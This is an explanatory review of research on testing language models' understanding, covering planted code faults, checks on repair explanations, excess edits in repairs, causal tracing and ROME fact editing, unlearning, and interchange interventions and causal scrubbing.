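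A model may remember the original program even if the planted error is new. It can then find the error by comparing the two versions, without understanding what the program does. Some evaluators therefore also change the rest of the program in ways that don't affect its behavior.

### Finding the same fault twice

This function should add up all the prices and take off a discount, given as a share between 0 and 1:

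```
def total_price(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        total += prices[i]
    return total * (1 - discount)
```

The error is in the third line, where `- 1` makes the loop stop before the last price. With prices of 10, 20 and 30 and no discount, the function returns 30 instead of 60. Here is an altered version with the same error:

```
def total_price(prices, discount):
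    # Sort the prices from lowest to highest
    average = 0
    if False:
        average = average / len(prices)
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        average += prices[i]
    return average * (1 - discount)
```

The comment is false, the name `average` is misleading, and the dead code under `if False` never runs. The two versions return the same result for every input. A subject who found the error by working out what the code does should be able to find it again.

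In a study presented in 2026 at ICST, a software-testing conference, researchers planted single-line errors in more than 1,300 Java and Python programs. The errors were wrong true-or-false conditions, misplaced `return` statements, off-by-one counts and swapped operators. Ten models each received the programs, with a description of what each program should do, and had to name the faulty line. When a model succeeded, the researchers altered the program and asked again in a fresh conversation. The experiment had 750,013 tasks. After the alterations, the models failed to find 78 per cent of the faults they had found before.

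Some of these failures may not be caused by the alterations. Suppose a model can narrow every fault down to four lines and then picks one at random. It finds 25 per cent of the faults, and only those go into the second round. Even if the alterations have no effect, it will miss 75 per cent of them the second time. An examiner can measure this by also repeating the question with the unaltered program.

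The alterations still had some effect. An earlier version of the study, with nine models, varied how many times the researchers applied an alteration to each program. After one alteration, the models found 43 per cent of the Python faults again, and after eight, 28 per cent. For Java, the figures were 15 and 7 per cent. Luck alone wouldn't produce this decline, but most of the loss came with the first alteration, so luck could still account for much of the 78 per cent.

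The type of alteration mattered too. In the earlier version, the models found 29 per cent of the faults again after the researchers gave variables misleading names, 25 per cent after they added misleading comments, and 19 per cent after they added dead code. Dead code also moves the faulty line down, so a model that miscounts lines could fail even if it has found the fault. But the models also missed most of the faults they had found before when the researchers only renamed variables, which doesn't move any lines.

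Misleading comments are a less reliable test. If the comment in `total_price` said that the last price was a deposit that the function should ignore, the third line would look correct. The program would behave as before, but the model would have different evidence about what it was meant to do. The description supplied with the program should make that clear, but a careful person might still report the comment as the mistake.

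### Sensitivity to familiar code

In an earlier paper, *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024), Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues tested whether models could complete a program equally well after a change that did not affect its behaviour. They called this a counterfactual test because it compares the model's answer with the one it would have given if one feature of the program had been different.

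One of their five changes turned an if-else statement around. If a program does one thing when `a > b` and another otherwise, it can equally well test `a <= b` and swap the two actions. Hooda and colleagues cut off the original and the altered program at the same place, asked a model to finish both, and ran the results against the problem's tests. With a score A of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the effect of a change on one problem is

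effect = |A(altered program) − A(original program)|.

The average effect covers the problems where the model passed with at least one version. For turned-around conditions, the average effect on GPT-4 was 6 per cent on simple problems and 15 per cent on harder, competition-style ones. For StarCoder, a smaller open model, it was 21 and 31 per cent. The formula also counts problems that a model solved only after the change, so these figures are not simply drops in accuracy.

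The effect on StarCoder depended on the direction of the change. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered its success rate by 17 per cent, but the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5 per cent. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. A model that worked from the meaning of the condition would have no reason to do worse in one direction, so StarCoder seems to have relied partly on how familiar the code looked. In a small test of repairing planted faults, Hooda and colleagues found even larger effects on a related model, OctoCoder, but it repaired only 15 per cent of the original programs, so there were few successes to compare. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

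The ICST researchers' original title was about how accurately models understand code. Their later title is about how changes to code affect models' ability to locate faults, which is a narrower claim than one about understanding in general. A model that names the wrong line may still be able to predict the program's output or write a good repair, and the experiment tests neither. A claim about understanding would also need a comparison with people, who rely on names and comments too. The researchers still conclude that models' reasoning about code often depends on features that don't affect what the code does, which is reasonable when limited to finding faults.

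### An oral examination for repair explanations

In the tests above, the model doesn't have to explain anything. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, developed a method that starts from a model's explanation of its own repair. The method, MetaReJ, imitates a viva, the oral examination in which a student defends a thesis. It works as follows:

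1. A model repairs a faulty function and explains the repair.
2. MetaReJ makes altered versions of the faulty function. Some behave exactly as the faulty function did, and others behave differently. It runs the available tests to check this. Versions of the first type must fail the same tests as the original, and versions of the second type must fail different ones.
3. It selects five versions of each type. For each one, it reminds the model of its original repair and asks how to fix the altered function.
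4. It then shows the model the original faulty function with each of the ten new explanations, and asks whether the explanation applies. The model can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. The model should say yes to explanations that came from equivalent versions and no to the others. Each wrong answer scores 1 and each "not sure" scores 0.5. If the average is above 0.5, MetaReJ marks the original explanation as incorrect.

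One example is a Java function that returned segments of stored text without always checking that they existed. Two repair systems, ReInFix and ThinkRepair, tried to fix it. ReInFix's explanation correctly identified the need for a check for a missing segment. ThinkRepair misidentified returning the segment as the mistake, and its patch was wrong but passed all the available tests.

MetaReJ rewrote the function's conditions in an equivalent form, and made another version with `>=` changed to `>`, which altered its behaviour. ThinkRepair incorrectly answered that its explanation for the equivalent version did not apply to the original, and that its explanation for the `>` version did. ReInFix answered correctly in both cases.

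Nguyen Tung and colleagues tried the method on 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, most of them for faults in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects. Human experts judged 69 per cent of the explanations incorrect. On average, MetaReJ caught 64 per cent of the incorrect explanations, and 92 per cent of the explanations it flagged were incorrect. If it had flagged every explanation, that second figure would have been 69 per cent.

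When MetaReJ flags an explanation as incorrect, it is right more often than when it passes one as correct. ReInFix was the best of the three systems, with 57 per cent of its explanations incorrect. MetaReJ flagged half of the incorrect ones and 9 per cent of the correct ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that an explanation is incorrect from 57 to 88 per cent, while a pass lowers it only to 42 per cent. ThinkRepair's explanations were more often incorrect, and about 72 per cent of those that passed were wrong.

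Bad explanations most often went undetected because the model's answers were consistent with its mistake. In one case, a function that made random strings failed to check for an empty list of allowed characters. ThinkRepair wrongly attributed the fault to a condition that used "and" instead of "or". It gave the same explanation for an equivalent version of the function and marked it as applying to the original. When MetaReJ deleted the condition, ThinkRepair gave a different explanation and marked it as not applying. These answers were consistent, so the bad explanation passed.

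Even so, altering the function worked much better than repeating the question. SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks for several more answers and compares them with the original, caught only 9 per cent of ReInFix's incorrect explanations. Both types of altered version were also necessary, because a model that always says an explanation applies gets every equivalent version right and only gets the others wrong.

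MetaReJ's published prompts include the original patch but not the explanation that went with it, so a good and a bad explanation of the same patch would get the same verdict. The model also never edits the altered functions. MetaReJ therefore tests whether a model can keep track of what its patch is for when the examiner changes the program, and uses the result to judge the explanation. The three systems used GPT-4o or a version of Code Llama, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

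### Repairs that change more than the fault requires

A planted fault also gives the examiner a known small repair to compare with the model's. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two errors in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Half of the functions needed a change to only one token (a single name, number or symbol). In one case where a one-line change was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, much of it to check for problems that the tests didn't cover. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's repair passed the same five tests.

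To measure this, Zhu and colleagues first define the distance between two versions of a function as the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Then

excess edit = distance(faulty version, model's repair) − distance(faulty version, minimal repair).

The body of the faulty `total_price` function has 30 tokens. The minimal repair removes `- 1`, which is two tokens, so its distance is 2 ÷ 30, or 0.07. A model could instead replace the whole body with `return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)`, which is also correct. This takes 21 changes, so the distance is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, and the excess is 0.63.

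This replacement is arguably better code than the original, so a large excess doesn't always mean a bad repair. Zhu and colleagues checked 100 correct repairs with large excesses by hand. Among the 96 they could classify, 82 per cent contained unnecessary changes and the rest were reasonable alternatives. They also measured whether a repair added branches and nested blocks, which make code harder to follow. The one-line `total_price` is simpler than the original by that measure because it has no loop.

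The researchers first asked the models, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." In a second test, they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives results for three models and the average over all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The excess figures cover only repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Passed, basic request | Passed, told to preserve code | Excess, basic request | Excess, told to preserve code |
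|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, without extended reasoning | 91.8% | 93.2% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Average of all 50 | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The extra words reduced the average excess by about a third and slightly increased the number of correct repairs, perhaps because a model that leaves working code alone has fewer chances to break it. GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half, even though the extra words gave it no information about the program, so much of that excess must have come from how it interpreted the request. The word "complete" may even have led it to add things.

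A small repair still deserves more trust, because a model has to choose the right token to correct the function by changing only one. Each model also had a description of what the function should do, so it could ignore the faulty code and write a new function. Among the correct repairs with the largest excesses, 63 per cent did this instead of making a local correction. Such a repair shows that the model can write the function, but not that it found the error or understood the original.

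A model can learn to make small repairs by habit. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of planted errors and their minimal repairs. It then fixed 93 per cent of new programs with the same types of error, changing almost nothing beyond what the repair needed. It fixed only 46 per cent of programs with types of error that weren't in its training, though those repairs were just as small. It had apparently learned to reverse particular types of damage. A model that remembered the original program could also make a minimal repair without understanding the program.

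A small repair is good evidence that a model understands the program only if the type of error is unfamiliar and the model is unlikely to remember the program. A large repair is hard to interpret unless the examiner asked for a small one. If the model was told to preserve the code and still replaced most of it, the examiner has more reason to suspect that it couldn't find the error.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

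Results with planted faults may not carry over to the faults that programmers make by accident. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted error only if the program's existing tests caught it, whereas a fault that a user reports has usually got past the project's tests. Accidental faults can also be omissions, like the missing check in the Java function that ReInFix repaired. Asking for the faulty line, as the ICST researchers did, works less well when the fault is a missing line.

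Examiners can reduce the difference between planted and natural faults. The most common errors in Zhu and colleagues' programs, 23 per cent of the total, involved adding, changing or removing checks for special cases. Some natural faults are also simple. The repair to Django's username check replaced `$` with `\Z`, a change as small as most repairs to planted errors.

The gap in difficulty between planted and real faults can be very large. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models by rewarding them for correct, small repairs to planted Python errors. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way fixed 78 per cent of planted errors of unfamiliar types, but a model of the same size fixed only 7 per cent of a set of real Java faults from Defects4J. The programming language and the programs also differed, so the origin of the faults can't explain the whole gap.

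The habit of making small repairs carried over from planted Python errors to natural Java ones. On the Java errors, the training cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average excess from 0.11 to 0.06, while its success rate stayed about the same.

Training models to resolve real issues like those in SWE-bench may do little to help them find and correct planted faults. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested models that other groups had trained this way. One test used deliberately damaged methods (functions that belong to a class) from Django, the project that supplies 46 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model was given the file and the error report from a failed test run, and had to find and correct the damaged method. The extra training produced little or no improvement on this test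 or on two others that involved writing Django code.

This suggests that skill at resolving real issues and skill at repairing planted faults are partly separate. But the models had been trained to work through a project in many steps, using tools, while Shibaev and colleagues gave them a single attempt without tools. This difference could explain the result even if planted and natural faults require the same understanding. To separate the two explanations, an examiner would need to test the same models on planted and natural faults from the same programs, with the same instructions and tools.

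## Researchers editing a fact stored in a language model

Researchers can test their understanding of a language model by editing it. They usually begin with a claim that a particular part of the network holds a fact or function, then change that part and check whether the model's answers change as expected. A method published in 2022 could make a model treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a doctor while leaving similar people's professions mostly unchanged. Its inventors took this as evidence that they had found where the model held such facts. Later experiments showed that the same edit also works on parts of the network that don't seem to hold the fact.

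### How causal tracing works

The models in these experiments are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to predict the next token.

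Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which hidden states matter when the model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject of the sentence, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
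3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one of the recorded hidden states, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

They repeat the third run for each token and layer. The effect of a hidden state is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.01, and restoring one state raises it to 0.41. That state's effect is the increase, 0.40.

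Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this seemed to come from the MLPs, which had a peak effect of 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the sentence.

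### The ROME edit and what it seemed to confirm

Meng and colleagues then tested this idea by changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer does. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one table of weights in an MLP as a memory. The table W takes a key k, a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and returns a value Wk, a list of numbers that represents the information the model has stored about that subject.

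To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds its key k\* by averaging the MLP's activity at the last token of the name over a set of short random contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but doesn't much alter how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W so that the output for any key k becomes

new output = Wk + s × (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk ÷ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

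C is a table of how the numbers in keys tend to vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. For the Space Needle's own key, s is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. For a subject with a very different key, s is close to 0, so the output hardly changes.

The researchers tested ROME on thousands of false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 100 per cent of the time with the original wording and 96.4 per cent of the time with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit wasn't supposed to affect, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before any editing. Ordinary retraining on the new fact worked just as well with the original wording, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4 per cent. After the edit to Pierre Curie's profession,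 the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at other tokens and layers. On average, it worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly where they had found the largest effects by tracing. They concluded that they probably had "an accurate understanding not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". The edit's success at the location they had traced seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

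In the same paper, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer can't show that the model had stored the fact there rather than in a neighbouring layer.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The tracing and editing results matched on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also matched for individual facts, using GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, but for many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, editing at layer 6 should work best for facts with large tracing effects there.

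They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where tracing suggested they should do better. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share only from 94.7 to 94.8 per cent.

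ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the difference between layers probably came from the last one. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they tested paraphrases and effects on similar subjects, and when they used a second dataset or GPT-2 XL, so the near-perfect scores probably don't fully explain the result.

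The high scores are the main problem for the original inference. If the scores are treated as pass rates, an edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time at the supposed location and about 96 per cent of the time at a wrong one. An examiner who initially gave the supposed location a 0.5 probability of being right would then raise it to only 0.51 after a successful edit.

Tracing restores a fact that noise has hidden, so replacing a fact may be the wrong task to compare with it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task. In their example, the model completes the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

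| Task | Noise added to the subject? | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | No | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | No | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | No | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | No | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Yes | Make it answer "Spain" despite the noise |

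The researchers tried each task with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and with two forms of retraining. The tracing effect explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained. The link was strongest for fact forcing, which has little practical use but is the task most similar to tracing. Even for that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

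Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to the same hidden state. An edit at layer 6 could outweigh a fact that the model retrieves at layer 18. Similarly, a filter that removes repeated names from a program's output works wherever the repeats come from.

### Editing at random locations

A researcher can make the same edit at randomly chosen locations to measure how often it succeeds at a wrong one. This gives the pass rate for a false claim about where the fact is stored, much as the program-repair tool Kali gave the pass rate for a subject with no understanding. But the comparison can mislead if the editing method favours the supposed location.

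Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how this can happen, using truthfulness instead of a single fact. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Earlier researchers had trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to distinguish true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch picked the 16 heads where similar classifiers were most accurate, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed list of numbers to each head's output.

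Wang and Veitch first repeated this edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did much better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This may be weaker evidence for the localisation than it appears, because the researchers had used the same activity both to choose the heads and to calculate the numbers to add, so the method may have suited those heads particularly well.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these worked as well as training all the heads, although none of the five had a high classifier score. If the same proportion held across the model, more than 200 single heads would pass the test, so passing it would not be a reason to conclude that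 truthfulness is located in a particular head.

Comparing an edit with edits at random locations is therefore more informative if each location gets the best edit available for it. Wang and Veitch accept that a successful edit shows that editing that location can change the behaviour. To show that the behaviour depends on that location, a researcher would need evidence that edits elsewhere work less well. Another approach is to work out a full account of a computation and test its predictions about the effects of many interventions.

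The chosen heads did have a slight advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave to ready-made answers, rather than looking at what it wrote. The heads may therefore have some special connection with truthful answers, even though they have no special control over what the model writes.

### Whether tracing and editing contradict each other

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Researchers use tracing to find which hidden states carry information about a fact while the model processes a sentence, and editing to find where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Tracing could correctly indicate that a fact passes through layer 18 even if layer 6 is the best place to change it, so the editing results don't show that tracing is wrong.

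Tracing was useful for drawing attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But it didn't help researchers choose the right layer to edit for a particular fact.

If tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, as this reply claims, a poor edit can't refute what tracing found, but a successful edit can't confirm it either, so the inference that Meng and colleagues drew fails. The researchers could reliably change the model's answer without correctly identifying where it stored the fact, which is the reverse of a student who can explain a program but can't change it.

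### What else should change when a landmark moves

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and it would still be the same height. Someone who understood how a model represents the Space Needle should be able to make an edit that changes the model's answers about the landmark's city and country but not its height, which is harder than changing one answer.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a set of tests for such consequences, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One example edit moves Rome from Italy to France, which should also change the country of the Colosseum. Another gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after edits to GPT-2 by ROME,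 MEMIT and a third method, MEND.

| What the question tests | Example after Prince gains a sibling | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Questions that lead to the subject indirectly | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
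| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, with at least 86.8 per cent of answers correct in every experiment. Logical consequences were especially difficult for well-known subjects, which have more related facts to update. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8 per cent of these questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still called logical generalisation the hardest category.

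The last row of the table measures side effects. Meng and colleagues tested for these by asking about similar subjects, which could miss damage to other facts about the same subject. ROME's design suggests why such damage occurs. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so in a sentence that starts with the Space Needle, the key for the name is the same whether the rest is about its city or its height. The edit therefore changes what the MLP returns in both cases. ROME chooses v\* to limit the damage, but it can't apply the change only to questions about location.

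Because ROME uses the subject's name as a key, its edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, lists this among ROME's limitations. It also argues that the model doesn't seem to store a fact in a single layer, since MEMIT gets better results by editing layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J together.

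Cohen and colleagues also tested putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. With LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. LLaMA could work out many of the consequences when the prompt contained the fact, so the low scores after editing aren't simply due to weak reasoning. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, only about a fifth were the old answer. The others were evasive, wrong in a new way or unrelated to the question, so ROME had changed more than the one fact, but mostly not in the ways that the new fact required.

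### Edits that are harder to undo

Where a model is edited may matter more under stricter tests. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues that some ways of finding a location are better than others. They distinguished methods such as causal tracing, which measure effects on the model's output, from methods that look for the stage at which the model retrieves a fact.

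In one experiment, researchers edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport the models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the retrieval stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states at each layer, then selected the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They compared editing these MLPs with editing parts of the model chosen by causal tracing, parts chosen at random, and the whole model.

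Edits guided by causal tracing did no better than edits to the whole model, consistent with the earlier results. But when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, edits at the retrieval stage produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than edits at other locations. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits at the retrieval stage. The researchers' explanation is that the other edits mostly changed how the model turned its knowledge into an answer and left the knowledge itself in place.

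The advantage didn't appear in every case. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most locations did about equally well. Still, an edit that holds up under a new question format and retraining is better evidence of where a fact is stored than one that only changes the original answer, because fewer locations pass those tests.

### Removing knowledge from a known place

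Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, such as private details, from a model without retraining it from scratch. Localised unlearning changes only the weights that supposedly hold that knowledge, in the hope of protecting everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors.

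They first used three existing methods to pick the 10 per cent of MLP units most relevant to those answers. Unlearning in randomly chosen units gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping knowledge in both models, though for one of them the best method came close on one measure. This could just mean that the three methods had picked the wrong units. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

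1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep.
2. They chose 10 per cent of its MLP units at random and trained only those on the facts it would later have to forget.
3. They made the model unlearn those facts by changing either the same units or a different random 10 per cent.

Knowing which units had learned the facts made no clear difference to unlearning. The researchers tried four unlearning methods on two models, with two measures of success and five repetitions, and none of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five repetitions could miss a small benefit, but the result rules out the idea that successful forgetting requires changing those units. However, the experiment measured which facts the models could still produce, and a model may stop producing a fact without losing it.

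In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference. They trained two models on personal details of invented people, letting training on each group's details change only a chosen set of individual weights. They then applied three leading unlearning methods and measured how precisely each had targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the right weights from the others. For e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simple method given the right locations scored 0.915.

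SimNPO removed the addresses from the models' answers nearly as well as the method with the right locations. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about other people's details and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. Models treated with the right-locations method leaked the fewest addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked more, and those treated with the other two methods leaked many. But SimNPO prevented leaks of phone numbers and driver's licence numbers just as well as the method with the right locations.

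These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Changing the wrong weights can stop a model from giving an answer, though the answer may be harder to recover if the right weights are changed. The evidence for the second point is weaker because the method that targeted the right weights also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Applying that method to a random set of weights of the same size would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

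### The state of the question in 2026

The experiments from 2022 and 2023 used models that are now far out of date, and even the 2026 experiment used models with only 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It isn't clear how well any of these results apply to the leading models. But whatever the model's size, a successful edit alone doesn't show where a fact is stored, so the researcher still has to compare it with equally good edits elsewhere in the model.

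Recent work on unlearning separates questions that earlier researchers tended to combine. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of which weights to update as a separate decision and examines whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where a model stores unwanted knowledge from how much structure that knowledge shares with knowledge the model should keep. If they share a lot of structure, editing exactly the right place could still damage the knowledge the model should keep.

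Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store a fact in any one place. They suggest that developers who must train a model on sensitive data could confine that data to chosen weights from the start, so that nobody has to find it later.

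## Researchers replacing part of a network to test an account of it

Researchers who edit a fact usually search for whatever change makes the model give the new answer, which is one reason such edits can work at random locations. A stricter test involves no search. Researchers record some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and copy them into the same part of the network while it processes a different input. They use their account of how the network works to predict the resulting output.

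### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The account under test is that the network adds x and y first, then z. If so, some part of the network should hold the value of x + y.

Given 1, 2 and 3, the network returns 6. The researchers also run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations of the part that supposedly holds x + y. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the account is right, the network adds 9 (from 4 + 5) to 3 and returns 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

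An answer of 12 wouldn't be enough to confirm or rule out the account. The table shows what the network would return if the part held something else and the rest of the network supplied what was missing.

| What the part really holds | After a swap from 4, 5, 6 | After a swap from 5, 9, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 14 |
| x only | 9 | 10 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
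| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Each number in 4, 5, 6 is three more than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3, so that swap gives 12 whichever two numbers the part adds. The swap from 5, 9, 4 tells them apart. Geiger and colleagues accept the account only if its prediction holds for every pair of inputs, which for single digits means a million pairs. With larger inputs, researchers try a sample and report

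interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the output matches the account's prediction ÷ swaps tried.

If 90 predictions out of 100 come true, the accuracy is 90 per cent.

An accurate classifier trained on the part's activations would be weaker evidence, because the network might never use x + y even if the classifier can read it from those activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which such a classifier finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention can't succeed on such information, because success requires the output to change.

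They also tried the method on language, using pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent right, and one with an older design got 46 per cent. The account was that a successful network compares matching phrases and then combines the results. The swaps partly supported this account for the BERT network and did not support it for the older one. This is the pattern to expect if the account explains the BERT network's success.

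### Replacing whatever an account calls irrelevant

An account also implies that some things don't matter. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test claims about what matters and what doesn't at the same time. Suppose a network takes three numbers and determines whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, another part combines the results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant.

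If this is right, researchers can make two kinds of replacement without harming the network's performance. While the network processes 5, 6, 7, they can give part A the activations it had for 8, 0, 4, because both lists begin with a number greater than 3. They can also give part C its activations from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the account allows in a single run, randomly choosing the inputs that supply the replacement activations.

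A simpler way to test whether a part matters is to set its activations to zero. Redwood Research objects that this can put the network into a state it never normally reaches, so performance may drop even if the part carries no relevant information. Activations taken from another input are of a kind the rest of the network normally receives, but they don't depend on the current input.

The result is a single score based on the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are:

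performance recovered = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after replacements) ÷ (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss).

A score of 100 per cent means that the replacements did not make the network perform worse, and 0 per cent means that it did no better than if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

Redwood Research applied this to a small network that judges whether the brackets in a sequence match. The initial account covered three attention heads. Two supposedly check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third supposedly checks that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The score was 88 per cent when the account also explained how the first two heads work, 84 per cent when it explained only the third, and 72 per cent when it explained all three. The most detailed account allows the most replacements,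 drawing on up to 51 inputs in one run, so it has more chances to fail. A vague account can therefore outscore a detailed one that contains more of the truth.

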